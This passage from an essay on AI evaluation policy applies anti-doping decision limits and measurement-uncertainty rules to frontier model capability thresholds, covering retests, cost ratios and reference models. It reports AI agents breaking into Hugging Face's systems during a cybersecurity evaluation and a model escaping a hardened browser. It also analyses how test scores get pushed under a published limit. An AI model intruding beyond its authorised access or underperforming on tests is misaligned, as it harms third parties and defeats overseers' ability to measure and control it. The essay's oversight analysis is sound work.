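For AI models, the hard part is estimating the cost of a miss. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Suppose that needless safeguards cost 200 million dollars and severe harm would cost 200 billion. If a missed model has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to such harm, a miss costs 2 billion on average, ten times as much as the safeguards, and the developer should act from a score of about 41%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, a miss costs 20 million on average,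 a tenth as much as the safeguards, and the limit is about 59%. People who disagree only about this probability can therefore place the margin on opposite sides of the threshold.

The developer is also badly placed to choose the ratio, because it pays for the safeguards while most of the harm would fall on others. If society's costs are 1 to 19 but the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage from a miss, the developer's own ratio is 1 to 1.9, and it does best by waiting until the score reaches 47%. This is a reason for a regulator, or at least someone outside the company, to set the ratio before the test.

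Earlier evidence also changes the limit. Suppose a model's predecessors and training suggest a true pass rate of about 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If missing a model above the threshold is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should then act at a test score of 46% or higher, instead of 38%. If the earlier evidence pointed to 50%, the limit would fall to 36%. WADA is right to ignore such information, because an athlete's reputation should not affect how a laboratory reads a urine sample. Models have no such claim to equal treatment, but letting a developer choose the starting assumption would in effect let it choose the limit.

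The rule also has the weakness of treating danger as if it jumped at the threshold. A model that can solve 51% of the tasks is hardly more dangerous than one that can solve 49%. If harm rises gradually with ability, a developer should give less weight to the chance that the model is slightly over the threshold and more to the chance that it is far over. A wide error range is then more worrying, because the model could be much more capable than its score suggests.

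Even so, people who use the rule have to state their assumptions. On METR's main estimate, there was roughly a 40% chance that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had doubled. Under the rule, that was enough to act on if missing the threshold would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as acting needlessly. Anthropic reported in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2, but that doesn't settle whether the company should already act as if it had.

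### Two limits with a retest between them

A developer could use both limits at once. It would treat a model as under the threshold if it scores below 38% and over the threshold if it scores above 62%, and test again if the score falls in between. The UKAS pressure rule described earlier works this way, but it also counts a pass or failure only if the measurement's expanded uncertainty is at most 2 kilopascals. Any less precise reading leads to a retest. A similar condition for AI would stop a developer from clearing a model with a test too small to show anything.

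The next table shows how often a single test would give each result.

| True pass rate | Below 38%: treat as under | Between: retest | Above 62%: treat as over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 11% | practically 0 |
| 40% | 41% | 59% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 59% | 41% |
| 70% | practically 0 | 11% | 89% |

The developer would rarely make a clear mistake, but would also rarely reach a verdict on a model near the threshold. A retest helps only if it uses new tasks and a different reasonable setup. If the developer averaged four such tests, the uncertainty would fall to 3.5 points and the limits would move to 44% and 56%. A model with a true pass rate of 60% would then score above the upper limit 88% of the time. A model exactly at the threshold would still score between the limits nine times out of ten, however many tests the developer averaged.

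OpenAI handled Astra in two similar stages, though without numerical limits. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay. After more testing, OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

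The second stage took 25 days, and the delay did little harm because the precautions were already in place. If OpenAI had kept using Astra as before while it ran more tests, the doubtful result would have had the same effect as a pass. A scheme with a retest therefore needs a default that applies until the retest is finished. In sport, the default protects the accused, so the athlete keeps competing. For a model that may be dangerous, the safeguards should stay on until a test clears it.

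Such a default takes a lot of computing power and delays training. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. It did this partly because of doubt about a threshold and partly in response to an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

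Retesting also lets a developer keep testing until it gets the result it wants. A model at the threshold has a 5% chance of scoring below 38% in one test. If the developer may stop at the first such score, the chance rises to 23% over five independent tests and to 51% over fourteen. Fixing the number of tests in advance and averaging all the results would prevent this. Someone outside the company would need a record of every run to verify how many tests the developer had done.

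A developer could also tune a model to stay just under a published limit. This is a problem if the score falls while the ability stays, but not if the model really becomes less capable, for example because the developer left virology papers out of the training data. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so one could test ten equally capable versions and submit the one with the lowest score. If each score had an independent error of 3 points, the lowest of the ten would on average be 4.6 points below the true value. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also lower its score without removing the ability, unless evaluators switch the safeguards off, as the UK AI Security Institute did for Astra. Private tasks help as well, because a developer cannot easily tune a model to fail tasks it has never seen.

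### What a common standard would have to fix

WADA's document works because it settles in advance everything a laboratory might otherwise decide after seeing the result. The table lists what an AI counterpart would need and which parts existed in 2026.

| What has to be fixed | WADA's version | Nearest equivalent for AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity measured | Which forms of the drug count | METR's 50% time horizon |
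| A standard setup | Required methods and number of determinations | ARC Prize's standard and adapted setups |
| Reference material | Urine with a known or agreed concentration | Open models that anyone can test, but with no known true ability |
| Comparison between evaluators | Three rounds a year, plus disguised samples | A few joint exercises by government institutes |
| A maximum uncertainty | 5% to 15% of the threshold | The EU's 30% for estimates of training compute |
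| A reporting rule | Decision limit, truncation and wording of the report | Developers' published verdicts, without an error rate |

Reference models are the hardest item, since nobody knows any model's true ability. A model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could still partly serve as a reference, because it stays the same for years and every evaluator can run an identical copy. The reference value would be the evaluators' consensus on its score, much as WADA's scheme uses a consensus between laboratories. This would reveal an evaluator whose results differ from the others', but not an error that all of them share.

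In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried something like this when they jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they compared results on general abilities, not dangerous ones. Evaluators could use regular rounds to measure the variation between setups, which the error budget above assumes is 5 points. Each round would need many participants. If five evaluators' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points. With thirty evaluators, the range would narrow to between 4 and 7.

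Independent assessors' access to AI companies is growing faster than the practice of comparing their measurements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) work inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which a standard would also need. But the assessors are there to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to measure the same capability separately and see whether they get the same score.

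A maximum uncertainty and a reporting rule are easier to devise, because standards bodies already have a general model. UKAS explains that ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires any laboratory that declares a pass or a failure to take measurement uncertainty into account. Many published test methods don't cover uncertainty, so the laboratory and its customer have to agree on a rule before testing starts. An AI evaluator and a developer could do the same by writing the threshold, the permitted uncertainty and the ratio of costs into their contract. The evaluator would then report the score, its uncertainty, the setup and the number of tests run. Like WADA's laboratories, it would also flag a result between the two limits instead of recording a simple pass.

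### Where the comparison with sport fails

Laboratories can reanalyse an old sample with better instruments, as Rickard found, but the amount of a drug in it does not depend on who analyses it or how. A model's capabilities depend partly on how people use it, and the same weights may achieve far more a year later with better software and tools. A verdict that a model is under a threshold therefore goes out of date. Google says that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in its own tests, and that evaluations should therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does.

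A margin also gives poor protection against bias. With the limit at 38%, a model exactly at the threshold goes undetected 5% of the time. If weak elicitation lowers its expected score by 5 points, that rises to 17%, and if it lowers the score by 10 points, to 41%. OpenAI tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings, and no sensible margin could cover an error of that size. In anti-doping, control samples and comparisons between laboratories keep bias small enough for the guard band to cover most of it. AI evaluators would have to show that their margin also covers most of the bias from elicitation before they could rely on a formula like WADA's.

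Tests also stop being useful quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. This was strong evidence of ability, but a test with only 20 tasks is imprecise. If the threshold were 50%, sampling error alone would put the limits at 32% and 68%, so any result from 7 to 13 tasks solved would require a retest. Evaluators also have little time to refine their estimate of a test's uncertainty before the best models can solve all of it.

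Many thresholds have no score to put a margin around. OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra partly because experts watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. No formula converts those observations into the "many" critical systems that the definition requires. Laboratories have a partial answer for tests that rely on human judgement. In one UKAS example, an examiner may classify a smell only if the sample was prepared correctly and the examiner showed 99.5% reliability in that day's proficiency test.

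A developer could treat its experts similarly by giving the same evidence to separate panels, asking each for the probability that the model is over the threshold, and publishing how far they disagree. The rule that weighs a miss against needless safeguards requires only that probability, so it works even without a score. If the panels settle on 20%, the developer should act whenever a miss would be more than four times as bad as needless safeguards. Checking whether such panels are reliable would take much longer than a daily smell test. If they gave a 5% chance to models that were over the threshold 20% of the time, ten such models would still all be under it about one time in nine.
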